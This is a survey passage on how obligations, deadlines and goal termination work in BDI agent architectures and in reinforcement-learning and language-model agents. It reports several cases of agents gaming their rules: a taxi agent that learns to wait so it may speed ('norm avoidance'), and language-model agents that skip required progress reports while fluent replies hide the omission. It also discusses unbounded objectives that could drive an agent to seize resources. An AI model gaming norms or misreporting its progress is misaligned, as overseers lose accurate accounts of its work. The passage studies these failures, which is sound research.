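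The U in these formulas is a weak "until", so an agent may keep an intention forever. Rao and Georgeff therefore add an axiom against infinite deferral, INTEND(φ) → A◇¬INTEND(φ), under which the agent eventually drops every intention. With this axiom, they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded.

The proof gives a designer little assurance. Rao and Georgeff point out that it doesn't use their axiom connecting intentions to actions, so the result follows whether or not the agent acts intentionally. Their system also requires an agent to believe that what it intends is possible. A blindly committed agent cannot drop its intention until it believes it has succeeded, so it can never come to believe that the seller's account has closed. The table's "continues" for that case therefore cannot occur in the logic. In a program, the bank's error message would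 produce that belief anyway, and the programmer would have to write some other rule for stopping.

Rao and Georgeff then prove a more useful result, that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only actions that it intends and does not lose its beliefs about the goal while acting. They argue that this avoids the "Little Nell" problem, in which an agent drops an intention because it believes that carrying it out will achieve the goal. A shopping agent with this fault would decide to pay, conclude that the seller will have the money, and cancel the payment as unnecessary. It must drop the intention only when it believes that the seller *has* the money.

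BOID has no commitment axiom, but its calculation has a similar effect. If the agent believes that it cannot pay by Friday, that belief blocks the intention to pay. If it believes that it has already paid, the intention adds nothing new. A BOID intention therefore ends on success or impossibility, much like a single-minded agent's. It does not end when its motive disappears, unless the designer requires the desire or obligation behind it to renew it in each round.

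Suppose an agent formed the intention to visit its sick mother because it ought to, and she recovers before the visit. Without the renewal rule, a B-I-O-D agent, which ranks intentions directly after beliefs, still makes the visit instead of going swimming. With the rule, the intention ends and the agent goes swimming. The rule makes the agent open-minded, but the agent must store the source of each intention or recalculate it in every round. The rule doesn't change how the agent ranks intentions, so an intention to see a film that is still supported by a desire survives and continues to outrank a new duty.

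### Deadlines and what remains after them

Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, distinguishes achievement obligations from maintenance obligations. An achievement obligation requires the agent to bring about a state at least once before a deadline, such as a buyer paying by Friday. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to maintain a state throughout a period, such as an account holder keeping at least $100 in the account until the end of the year.

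An achievement obligation, such as an obligation to pay, needs a deadline. Without one, an agent could postpone payment forever and never violate the obligation. Rao and Georgeff's axiom against infinite deferral assumes that an agent will not postpone an intention forever. A deadline rules out endless postponement of an obligation by setting a date that someone can check.

An obligation may or may not persist after its deadline. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues) classifies deadlines by whether the obligation persists afterwards, whether it concerns achievement or maintenance, and whether there is an explicit sanction. A late conference review is worthless once the organisers have announced their decisions, but a tenant who misses the rent day still owes the rent. N-2APL suits the review better than the rent, because it drops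 a plan from the schedule once the plan can no longer meet its deadline. The tenant's program would therefore stop trying to pay as soon as the rent became overdue. A programmer could issue a new obligation for the overdue rent, but unless it had its own deadline, the agent could postpone it indefinitely.

In their 2015 work on goals, Governatori and colleagues use the symbol ⊙, which joined Alice's ranked outcomes, for successive obligations as well:

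drive_car ⇒ ¬damage ⊙ compensate ⊙ foreclosure

A driver ought not to damage other people's property. A driver who does ought to pay compensation, and one who fails to pay faces foreclosure. Each violation brings the next obligation into force, so the first violation does not release the agent. The sequence must end because the list is finite.

An agent that drops a goal may also have to tell others. Levesque and colleagues describe two drivers, A and B, who agree that A will lead until B knows the way home. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to abandon the goal, and an ordinary intention would let him drive off without telling B. Under their definition of a shared commitment, a driver who privately discovers that the goal is impossible or already achieved acquires a new goal of making this known to both. An agent that shared a commitment with the seller and found that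 it could not pay would stop trying to pay and start trying to tell the seller. In BOID, by contrast, the programmer had to write a separate obligation rule to get Al to tell Bob that he would not do Bob's task.

### An argument that obligations stay bounded

An unbounded objective is one that always leaves the agent a reason to do more, whatever it has already done. "Earn as much money as possible" is unbounded because there is always more money to earn. "Pay the seller $35 for this invoice" seems not to be. The properties of the agents described so far suggest an argument that positive duties can generally be like the invoice:

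1. An obligation produces a goal with a finite condition, so some state of the world counts as having met it.
2. The goal ends when the agent achieves it, believes it impossible, lets it expire, overrides it or loses the motive for it.
3. While the goal lasts, it competes for time with the agent's other goals.
4. The agent serves it with any adequate plan from a finite library and does not search for the best possible plan.

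If all four are true, an obligation adds a limited amount of work, after which it gives the agent no reason to act.

The claim that these properties together keep a duty bounded is an inference from the work on these architectures. The designers do not make it themselves, and each premise has exceptions. Rao and Georgeff introduced their properties to model different types of rational agent, and Alechina and colleagues introduced theirs to get a scheduler that could decide quickly.

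### Duties without a finish

No state completes a maintenance obligation. The account holder who must keep $100 in the account still has that obligation after having $100 there on Monday. Under Rao and Georgeff's axiom, an agent eventually drops its maintenance intentions too, but they note that a designer could avoid this by applying the axiom only to intentions to act. The logic then no longer requires maintenance intentions to end.

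An end date limits how long the duty lasts but not how much effort it takes in the meantime, which depends on how the agent maintains the state. The agent can wait until the balance falls below $100 and then make a deposit. Each shortfall produces an ordinary goal with a finite condition, and the agent does nothing between shortfalls. But the account is briefly below the limit each time, so this agent violates the obligation before correcting the balance. An agent that prevents shortfalls has to act earlier, and there may always be another precaution to take, such as moving in more money or cancelling payments that might fall due. To keep the agent from adding precautions indefinitely, the designer has to specify how much prevention is enough, for instance a reserve of $50 above the limit.

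Even an ordinary goal can fail to end if the agent never becomes sure of its result. An agent that has to reach a seller who doesn't answer may never have grounds to believe that the seller is unreachable. If it gives up only when it believes success is impossible, it will keep sending messages until the deadline, or forever if there is none. A limit on the number of attempts solves this without requiring the agent to decide whether the seller is reachable.

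The shared commitments of Levesque and colleagues contain a subtler case, because the new goal is mutual belief that the original goal is impossible. Each party must believe this, believe that the other believes it, and so on. If messages can get lost, the sender of the last message never knows whether it arrived, so no finite exchange of confirmations can establish mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the parties can always reach mutual belief. They also note that the parties can use the reason q to end the commitment at an expiry date. A practical agent would accept a single acknowledgement and stop.

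### Making sure that a finite goal succeeds

The best-known objection to treating a finite condition as a limit uses the cauldron in Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, used the example in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. A broom that maximises the *probability* that one cauldron is full always has more to do, although the task seems modest. Even at 99.9% certainty, it can use any spare resources to raise the probability slightly.

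The same reasoning applies to a $35 debt. Suppose a transfer fails 1% of the time, and each check finds and repairs 90% of the remaining failures. The chance that the seller is still unpaid is 0.1% after one check, 0.01% after two, and 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ after n, so it never reaches zero. An agent that maximises the probability of payment therefore keeps checking until the deadline, and would look for ways to check faster.

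This agent will stop checking if each check has a price. If an unpaid bill costs $100 and a check costs 5 cents, the first check reduces the expected loss by 90 cents and the second by 9 cents. A third would save less than 1 cent, so the agent stops after two. This works only if the price includes all the harm the extra effort causes. Soares also pointed out that the broom's objective left out much that mattered, such as the flooded workshop.

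A typical BDI agent avoids the problem differently. It either believes a statement or doesn't, so once a confirmation makes it believe that the seller has the money, it has no reason to check again. The programmer has in effect decided that one confirmation is enough, and a seller will occasionally go unpaid because the transfer failed after the bank confirmed it.

A designer who wants to use probabilities can let the agent accept any plan whose probability of success exceeds a threshold. This limits how much success the agent requires, but does not exclude excessive plans. With a threshold of 98%, the agent can accept a single transfer, but it can also accept an absurd plan to take over the bank, if it can think of one that is likely enough to work. The finite plan library excludes such plans, provided that nobody has written one into it.

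Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) offers a compromise for agents without a library. The agent starts with a distribution over actions that seem normal, such as those people usually take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is a tenth, any kind of harm is at most ten times as likely as it would be if the agent picked from the whole distribution. This guarantee is weak if normal actions are fairly dangerous. Otherwise, the agent gets some of the benefit of searching without favoring the most extreme option.

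### What happens when the agent looks for the best plan

Several of the normative architectures give up the fourth premise at least partly. ν-BDI chooses the plan with the highest utility instead of the first adequate one, and its score has no maximum because every fulfilled norm adds to it. But ν-BDI uses the score only to compare the plans it already has for an event in its queue. It has no plan for finding more norms to fulfil, so the unlimited score does not produce an unlimited search. If a designer used the same formula to generate goals, the agent would always have a reason to get into situations that trigger norms and then comply with them.

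The earthquake-response agent goes further, because it builds its own plans and looks for the best one. Its utility still has a limit, since no plan can score higher than one that achieves every goal without penalties, like the plan worth 43 in the earthquake test. The agent can reach that limit because the model assumes that actions always have their expected effects. If building the hospital could fail, the expected score would always be a little below 43, and the agent would have a reason to add precautions, though the plan's maximum length would restrict how many it could add.

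An agent with a finite plan library can still run forever. Even a single plan can cause this if its last step posts its own goal again. More commonly, outside events cause the repetition by triggering the same obligation again and again.

### Five requests in an eight-hour day

Suppose an agent works eight hours a day and has a duty to help any colleague on the day they ask. Each request takes two hours of the agent's undivided attention. One day, a request arrives at the start of each of the first five hours. The agent also has a goal of its own, a report that takes two hours.

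If the agent is social, its obligations override its desires. It helps the first four colleagues, from hour 0 to hour 8, but fails to help the fifth and never starts the report. Each goal was finite, and the agent used an adequate plan for each and ended each correctly, but meeting its obligations still took the whole day.

This exposes a weakness in the premise about competition. Competition for time limits a goal only if other goals sometimes take priority over it, and a social agent never puts its desires ahead of an obligation that takes up the same time. Dignum and colleagues come close to this point when they remark that an agent short of resources might put its own desires first, since it could otherwise never fulfil them, but they do not develop this into a rule.

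Changing the order does not repair the fault. The five requests and the report take twelve hours, and the day has eight, so two tasks remain undone in any order:

| Ranking | Requests met | Report written | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests first | 4 | no | one request and the report |
| Report first | 3 | yes | two requests |

Putting the report first seems a reasonable compromise only because the report takes two hours. If the agent had eight hours of its own work, the same ranking would leave every colleague without help. A ranking sets the order of goals but not how much time each one gets, so it cannot represent "spend about half the day on each".

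Ranking the tasks equally doesn't set the amount either. Suppose a BOID agent has a report to write and five requests to handle, and believes that any four of these six tasks will fill its day. If all six have equal rank, they produce fifteen extensions, one for every choice of four, and ten of them include the report. An agent that picks an extension at random writes its report on two days out of three, on average. With n requests, where n is at least three, its chance of writing the report is 4/(n + 1), which falls to one in ten with thirty-nine requests.

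The problem gets worse if missed requests persist, as overdue rent does. The social agent meets four of its five daily requests, so its backlog grows by one each day. After twenty working days, the backlog is twenty requests, or forty hours of work. Alechina and colleagues designed N-2APL for agents with too little time, but its guarantee concerns which tasks the agent drops and does not limit the share of the agent's time that obligations may take.

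If colleagues stop asking for help, this agent finishes its backlog and writes its report, whereas Soares's broom finds more to do even when nothing happens. The difference depends on how the designer words the duty. An obligation to "help when asked" is triggered by a colleague's request, but an obligation to "see that no colleague needs help" would send the agent looking for people in need, and it would usually find more.

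### A narrower trigger, a quota or a time limit

A designer can repair the duty by changing its condition, by counting requests or by limiting the time they take.

With a **narrower trigger**, the agent ought to help only if, for example, the colleague would otherwise miss an important deadline and nobody else is available. If two of the five requests qualify, the agent spends four hours helping and has four left. It can refuse the other three without violating any obligation. But the designer is relying on a forecast that few requests will qualify. On a day when all five do, the agent again ought to help everyone, which would take ten hours when it has only eight.

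A quota of two requests a day limits how many an agent helps with, regardless of their importance, so an agent that has helped with two trivial matters will refuse an urgent third. It limits the agent's time only if the requests are of similar length.

A **time limit** of four hours a day for requests fixes the amount directly. The table compares the three for five requests of different lengths, all arriving early enough for the agent to use the whole day:

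| Repair | Half an hour each | Two hours each | Four hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower trigger, all five qualify | helps 5, has 5½ hours left | helps 4, has none left | helps 2, has none left |
| Quota of two | helps 2, has 7 hours left | helps 2, has 4 hours left | helps 2, has none left |
| Limit of four hours | helps 5, has 5½ hours left | helps 2, has 4 hours left | helps 1, has 4 hours left |

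Only the time limit protects the agent's own goals in every column without making the agent refuse short requests it has time for. However, an agent that has used its four hours would refuse to help in an emergency unless the designer exempts emergencies. That exemption would need its own limit, or emergencies could leave no time for the agent's own goals.

A designer could approximate a time limit in N-2APL without changing the language. The designer would give the program a goal of spending four hours on its own work by the end of the day, ranked above ordinary requests and below emergencies. The scheduler would place this goal before considering the requests, and only two of them would fit in the remaining time. Four one-hour goals would be better than a single four-hour goal because the scheduler drops whole plans. In a five-hour emergency, the agent would then lose one hour of its own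 work instead of all four.

The designer must also decide whether the limit belongs to the agent or to the norm. If it belongs to the agent, the colleagues it refuses still have a valid claim to its help, and it incurs a sanction for each refusal. If the norm requires no more than four hours of help a day, the agent does the same work, but refusing the third colleague is not a violation and the organisation has nothing to punish.

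## Obligations in agents that learn

The programmers of the systems described so far wrote the rules and plans by hand, so anyone who opens such a program can find the obligation, its rank and the plan that fulfils it. Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns a policy, which assigns an action to each situation, that brings the most reward over time. A language model learns from a very large body of text and uses billions of numerical parameters to produce its next sentence or tool call. Either kind of agent may have no list of obligations to extend, no number like BOID's ρ to settle conflicts between them, and no finite plan library for a designer to read beforehand.

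Designers can put an obligation in a learning agent's reward, in a separate reasoning module that works with the learner, or in the written instructions that a language model receives. The choice affects which of the earlier safeguards the agent keeps: an explicit order for resolving conflicts, a deadline, and a condition that ends the goal.

### Duties in the reward

The most direct method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation. Suppose a shopping agent loses 100 points if it still owes the seller $35 after Friday. It will default whenever it expects to gain more than 100 points by doing so. Only the relative size of the penalty and the gain determines whether duty or desire takes priority. The agent can take the deadline into account if it can observe the date. The goal ends once the seller has the money, because the penalty can no longer apply.

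Alcaraz (2026) rejects this method for norms in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis written under van der Torre, one of BOID's designers. An unbounded reward can always grow large enough to outweigh a fixed penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation does not help either, because a reward of −5 would rise to 0 and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

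*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes another way of turning norms into numbers, using a function that gives each norm a degree of compliance. A control program can then adjust its behaviour continuously instead of only sorting actions into permitted and forbidden. This suits a norm such as keeping a safe distance, but it suits a debt less well because an agent that had paid $30 of the $35 might score 86% while the seller still had a claim to the other $5.

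A designer can also keep norms out of the reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a method that searches for the policy that best accomplishes a mission among those that satisfy the norms, so the agent cannot violate a norm to gain more reward. The temporal logic it uses can require something to happen within a given number of steps, so norms can still include deadlines. The method does not yet deal with conflicts between norms, and it finds no policy if none satisfies all of them. The agent also has to learn how likely each action is to lead to each situation, and Alcaraz doubts that it could store this information for a large environment.

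### How the Pinocchio pipeline judges an action

The thesis presents an architecture called π-NoCCHIO, which combines a reinforcement learner that pursues reward with a separate module that reasons about norms. The thesis takes its title from Pinocchio, whose companion, Jiminy Cricket, acts as his conscience. The learner corresponds to Pinocchio and the module to Jiminy.

Earlier designs placed such a module in front of the learner to filter its actions. Alcaraz points out that a learner confined to legal actions never experiences the consequences of illegal ones, so it is unprepared when every available action breaks some norm. In π-NoCCHIO, the module evaluates each action afterwards, and the learner discovers for itself which actions lead to violations.

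The designer supplies the norms, and may write them or extract them from data. Alcaraz reviews 15 years of methods for extracting norms but does not settle on one. The pipeline can learn the exceptions itself, using an algorithm called ARIA. ARIA takes a table of past decisions and builds a diagram of arguments that attack one another. It starts with a single argument, adds one attack at a time, and looks for the diagram that predicts the decisions with the fewest errors. If two diagrams tie, it picks the one with fewer attacks.

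On six public data sets, ARIA's accuracy averaged 91.5%, against 89.5% for a standard classifier. That lead comes entirely from one set of heart-disease records, and the standard classifier was about two points better on the other five. The sets cover votes, diagnoses, flowers and wines, so they do not test exceptions to norms. The closest test of normative decisions used 200 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. ARIA's diagram reached 98.4% on the test data. In one case it favoured two people crossing legally over five crossing illegally.

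Each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, has an "avatar", a model made up of its arguments and of rules for when they apply. After every action, the judge goes through the norms one at a time:

1. It translates the situation into facts, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "a car park within 40 metres".
2. It uses each avatar's rules to turn these facts into arguments for or against applying the norm.
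3. It pools the arguments and accepts those that nothing attacks, then those whose attackers an accepted argument defeats, and so on.
4. If two arguments attack each other and leave the norm undecided, a ranking of the parties removes the attack from the lower-ranked side. A norm that is still undecided does not apply.
5. It returns −1 if the norm applies and the agent has not complied, and 0 otherwise.

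Suppose a taxi stops on a road where the norm forbids stopping, beside an almost empty car park. The company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt, but the police avatar defeats this exception by arguing that parking is available nearby. The norm therefore applies, and the judge returns −1.

This procedure determines whether a norm has an exception, but not which of two applicable norms should take priority. When two norms conflict, the judge adds up the violations, so two minor ones count for more than one serious one. Alcaraz suggests giving norms different weights, or reporting each norm's violations separately and ranking them.

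### How the judgment reaches the learner

The learner keeps two running estimates for every action *a* in every situation *s*. Q_R estimates the total future reward, and Q_V the total of future violation signals. After each step, it corrects both by the same formula, shown here for the reward:

Q_R(s, a) := Q_R(s, a) + α(R + γ max Q_R(s′, a′) − Q_R(s, a))

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and the discount γ makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones.

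To choose an action, the agent keeps only those with the highest Q_V, and then takes the one among them with the highest Q_R. In one of Alcaraz's worked examples, a taxi in a 50 km/h zone has a customer waiting at the roadside and a parking space nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
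| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The agent drives at 50 km/h to the parking space. It ranks norms above the task as firmly as a social BOID agent ranks obligations above desires, and to this extent it keeps an explicit order for resolving conflicts.

Under strict ranking, the slightest difference in expected violations outweighs any difference in reward. Alcaraz therefore adds a tolerance, δ. Suppose one action has an expected violation of 0 and a reward of 10, and another has an expected violation of −0.2 and a reward of 15. The strict agent takes the first, and an agent with a δ of 0.3 takes the second. Without the tolerance, the agent could also keep giving up reward to reduce an already tiny risk, which would turn a finite duty into an unbounded objective.

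Once training ends, the designer can remove the avatars, which keeps the parties' private information out of the finished product. The finished agent therefore contains estimates shaped by the obligations, but not the obligations themselves. Investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident to see which norms applied. The agent trains with switches for known norms, so an operator can turn these norms on or off but cannot add new ones. N-Jason, by contrast, accepts a norm its programmer did not foresee if its library contains a suitable plan.

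### What the taxi tests showed

Alcaraz tested the architecture on a ten-by-ten grid, where a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a building. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The agent learned for two million steps in each of the first two environments, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

| Environment | What is different | Result |
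|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic version | Reward of 77, against a best possible 79 without violations |
| Taxi-B | Waiting costs nothing until a passenger is aboard | The best possible reward, 140.5, without violations |
| Taxi-C | An operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | The agent obeyed the operator |
| Taxi-D | A short cut crosses one pavement square | The strict agent kept off it, and an agent with a δ of 1 took it, at the cost of one violation |

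These results show that the judge's signal can teach a small agent to respect prohibitions that have exceptions. They offer little evidence of how the method compares with others, because Alcaraz tested only the strict and tolerant versions of the same agent. The taxi tests also used hand-written avatars, and ARIA was tested separately, so nobody has yet run the whole pipeline from data to behaviour.

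### Whether the penalty motivates action

All three taxi norms are prohibitions, so the tests do not show whether the agent would fulfill an obligation. The definitions do cover obligations, and the judge returns −1 whenever an obligation's condition holds but the required state does not.

Such a penalty can do more than a filter. Suppose a passenger collapses and the agent ought to call the guard. The agent receives −1 for every step without a call, so calling has the highest Q_V, and the agent calls even if doing so brings no reward. To learn this, it must have encountered collapses in training and tried calling. An obligation therefore motivates action, but only through the penalty for neglecting it. Fulfilling an obligation adds nothing to the score, which is at most 0, so the agent has no reason to seek out duties to fulfil, unlike an agent that generated goals with ν-BDI's formula.

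The agent can also score 0 by never taking on the obligation. Suppose the norm is that an agent that has ordered a book ought to have paid for it. Ordering at one step and paying at the next incurs one violation, and never ordering incurs none, so the strict agent never buys a book, however large the reward.

A designer can correct this by making the norm apply only if the agent has ordered the book *and* Friday has passed. This preserves the deadline, provided that the agent can observe the date. In Taxi-A, the agent saw the time only in blocks of five steps, so it could not tell when morning was about to end and lost its two points by taking a needless step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Alcaraz used in the tests, a violation 100 steps away counts for only about 0.37 of an immediate one. For tasks of limited length, he advises against discounting violations at all.

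If Friday passes without payment, the penalty recurs at every step, so the agent still has a reason to pay. This suits overdue rent better than N-2APL does. If the seller's account has closed, every action has the same expected violations, so the agent goes back to maximising its reward and needs no explicit rule for dropping an impossible duty. But this depends on accurate estimates. If the estimates for two equivalent actions differ by a thousandth, a strict agent will treat the difference as real and may keep sending transfers.

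In Taxi-B, the agent found another way around a norm. The taxi may speed when it is late, so the agent learned to wait for evening, when the rules counted a taxi with a passenger as late. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Similarly, a tram allowed to speed only when behind schedule could linger at a stop, collect more passengers and then speed.

The proposed remedy holds an agent responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The simplest version, Lex, gives first priority to avoiding violations, then to avoiding non-compliance excused by an exception the agent is responsible for, and then to reward. Lex-C also favours reaching the designer's goals by the most compliant route. Lex-O makes an allowance for an agent that triggers an exception while pursuing another legitimate goal, such as sharing electricity with its neighbours.

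Alcaraz compared the agents on six small cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. But the cases illustrate Alcaraz's own definition, and actions in them always have the expected effect. Lex-C and Lex-O also need the designer to label the goals.

### Language models inside BDI agents

A designer can instead keep the BDI program and use a language model for parts of its work. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents for writing and testing software. In one plan, the agent asks a language model whether a task is feasible and, if so, has the model write the code. The plan library therefore limits which steps the agent takes, but not what the model produces in each step.

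Obligations are separate records that name who owes what to whom and under what condition. For example, once the coding agent has finished a task, the testing agent ought to check the code for privacy leaks. A reasoning component is meant to use these norms to reject or revise unsuitable goals, remove plans that break a rule, and monitor actions as the agent performs them. These checks act as filters, while commitments give agents a positive motive to act. A commitment states that one agent will bring something about for another if a condition holds. The system would use each commitment to generate a plan for coordinating the two agents, and a broken commitment would create a new one, such as passing the work to a human reviewer.

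The design still handles the end of a goal well, since an agent drops the goal of fixing a bug that turns out not to be one. But it reduces a deadline to a label. The commitment to review code within a day has "Review_Within_24h" as its content, and a program would need further rules to connect that name to a clock. Dam and colleagues give no order of priority for conflicting obligations. They have built the core of the individual agents but have left programming and testing the normative reasoning to future work.

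The hand-written part can still go wrong, as it does in their sample code. A task should count as incomplete if it is either new or under revision, but the printed rule requires both. A new task would never qualify, so the agent would never write any code for it.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which a language model updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions within a BDI structure. The intentions remain explicit, so a program can still check when to end them. But the model resolves conflicts between duties without a fixed priority order, so there is no ranking that shows in advance which duty would take precedence.

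*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) offers a shared vocabulary for recording an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and tests it with language models and in a logic-based agent platform. It lists 18 questions that someone should be able to answer from the records, including which desire an intention fulfils, what justifies the intention, and when it begins and ends. Such a record would keep the reason for a goal and its end condition. None of the questions concerns obligations or priorities, so a debt could appear only indirectly, for instance as the justification for an intention.

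### Duties in written instructions

If a language-model agent has no such structure, its duty may be just a sentence in its instructions. No deontic event, like the one in the work of Dignum, Morley and colleagues, then signals that the duty is due, so the model has to act on the sentence at the right time.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tests this with duties to report progress. It compared three duties on nine deployments of language-model agents. The agents met a duty concerning their final reply 99.0% of the time. During the task, they met a duty to report with a status sentence only 43.7% of the time and a duty to send a machine-readable report only 57.4% of the time. They usually failed by omitting the report, and a fluent reply could hide the omission. Compliance recovered at the last checkpoint, so the agents were not simply forgetting the instruction as the task went on. On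 a different task, a one-step IT helpdesk request, the gap was still statistically significant on seven of the nine deployments.

These duties had a clear trigger and end, and reporting should rarely conflict with the task itself. Yet the agents often skipped the duty, even with every safeguard that words can provide. An N-2APL agent would have represented each report as a goal with its own deadline.

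*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. A duty worded this way has no natural end, like a duty to see that no colleague needs help. The proposed limits concern timing, such as leaving background work until the user is away and spare computing power is available. This scheduling protects the user's own tasks, but it doesn't determine which need comes first or when the agent has done enough.

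*AutoBuddy* (2026) tests such agents in a simulated workplace. Nobody gives the agent a task. It must read its user's emails, chats, meetings and documents, work out what the user owes to other people, and then do the work. This is harder than the related test PROBE, in which an agent finds a single obstacle and selects an action to remove it but does not have to carry it out. As with the $35 debt, a request in an old email creates a duty that nobody mentions again. The agent has no separate record of obligations, so it must get any deadline or order of importance from the documents.

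The duties in AutoBuddy's test are still the user's own, so an agent that performs them is serving the user. The duty to call the guard is different because the user may want the agent to finish booking a hotel first. An agent could complete every outstanding task in the simulated workplace and still ignore the passenger on the floor.
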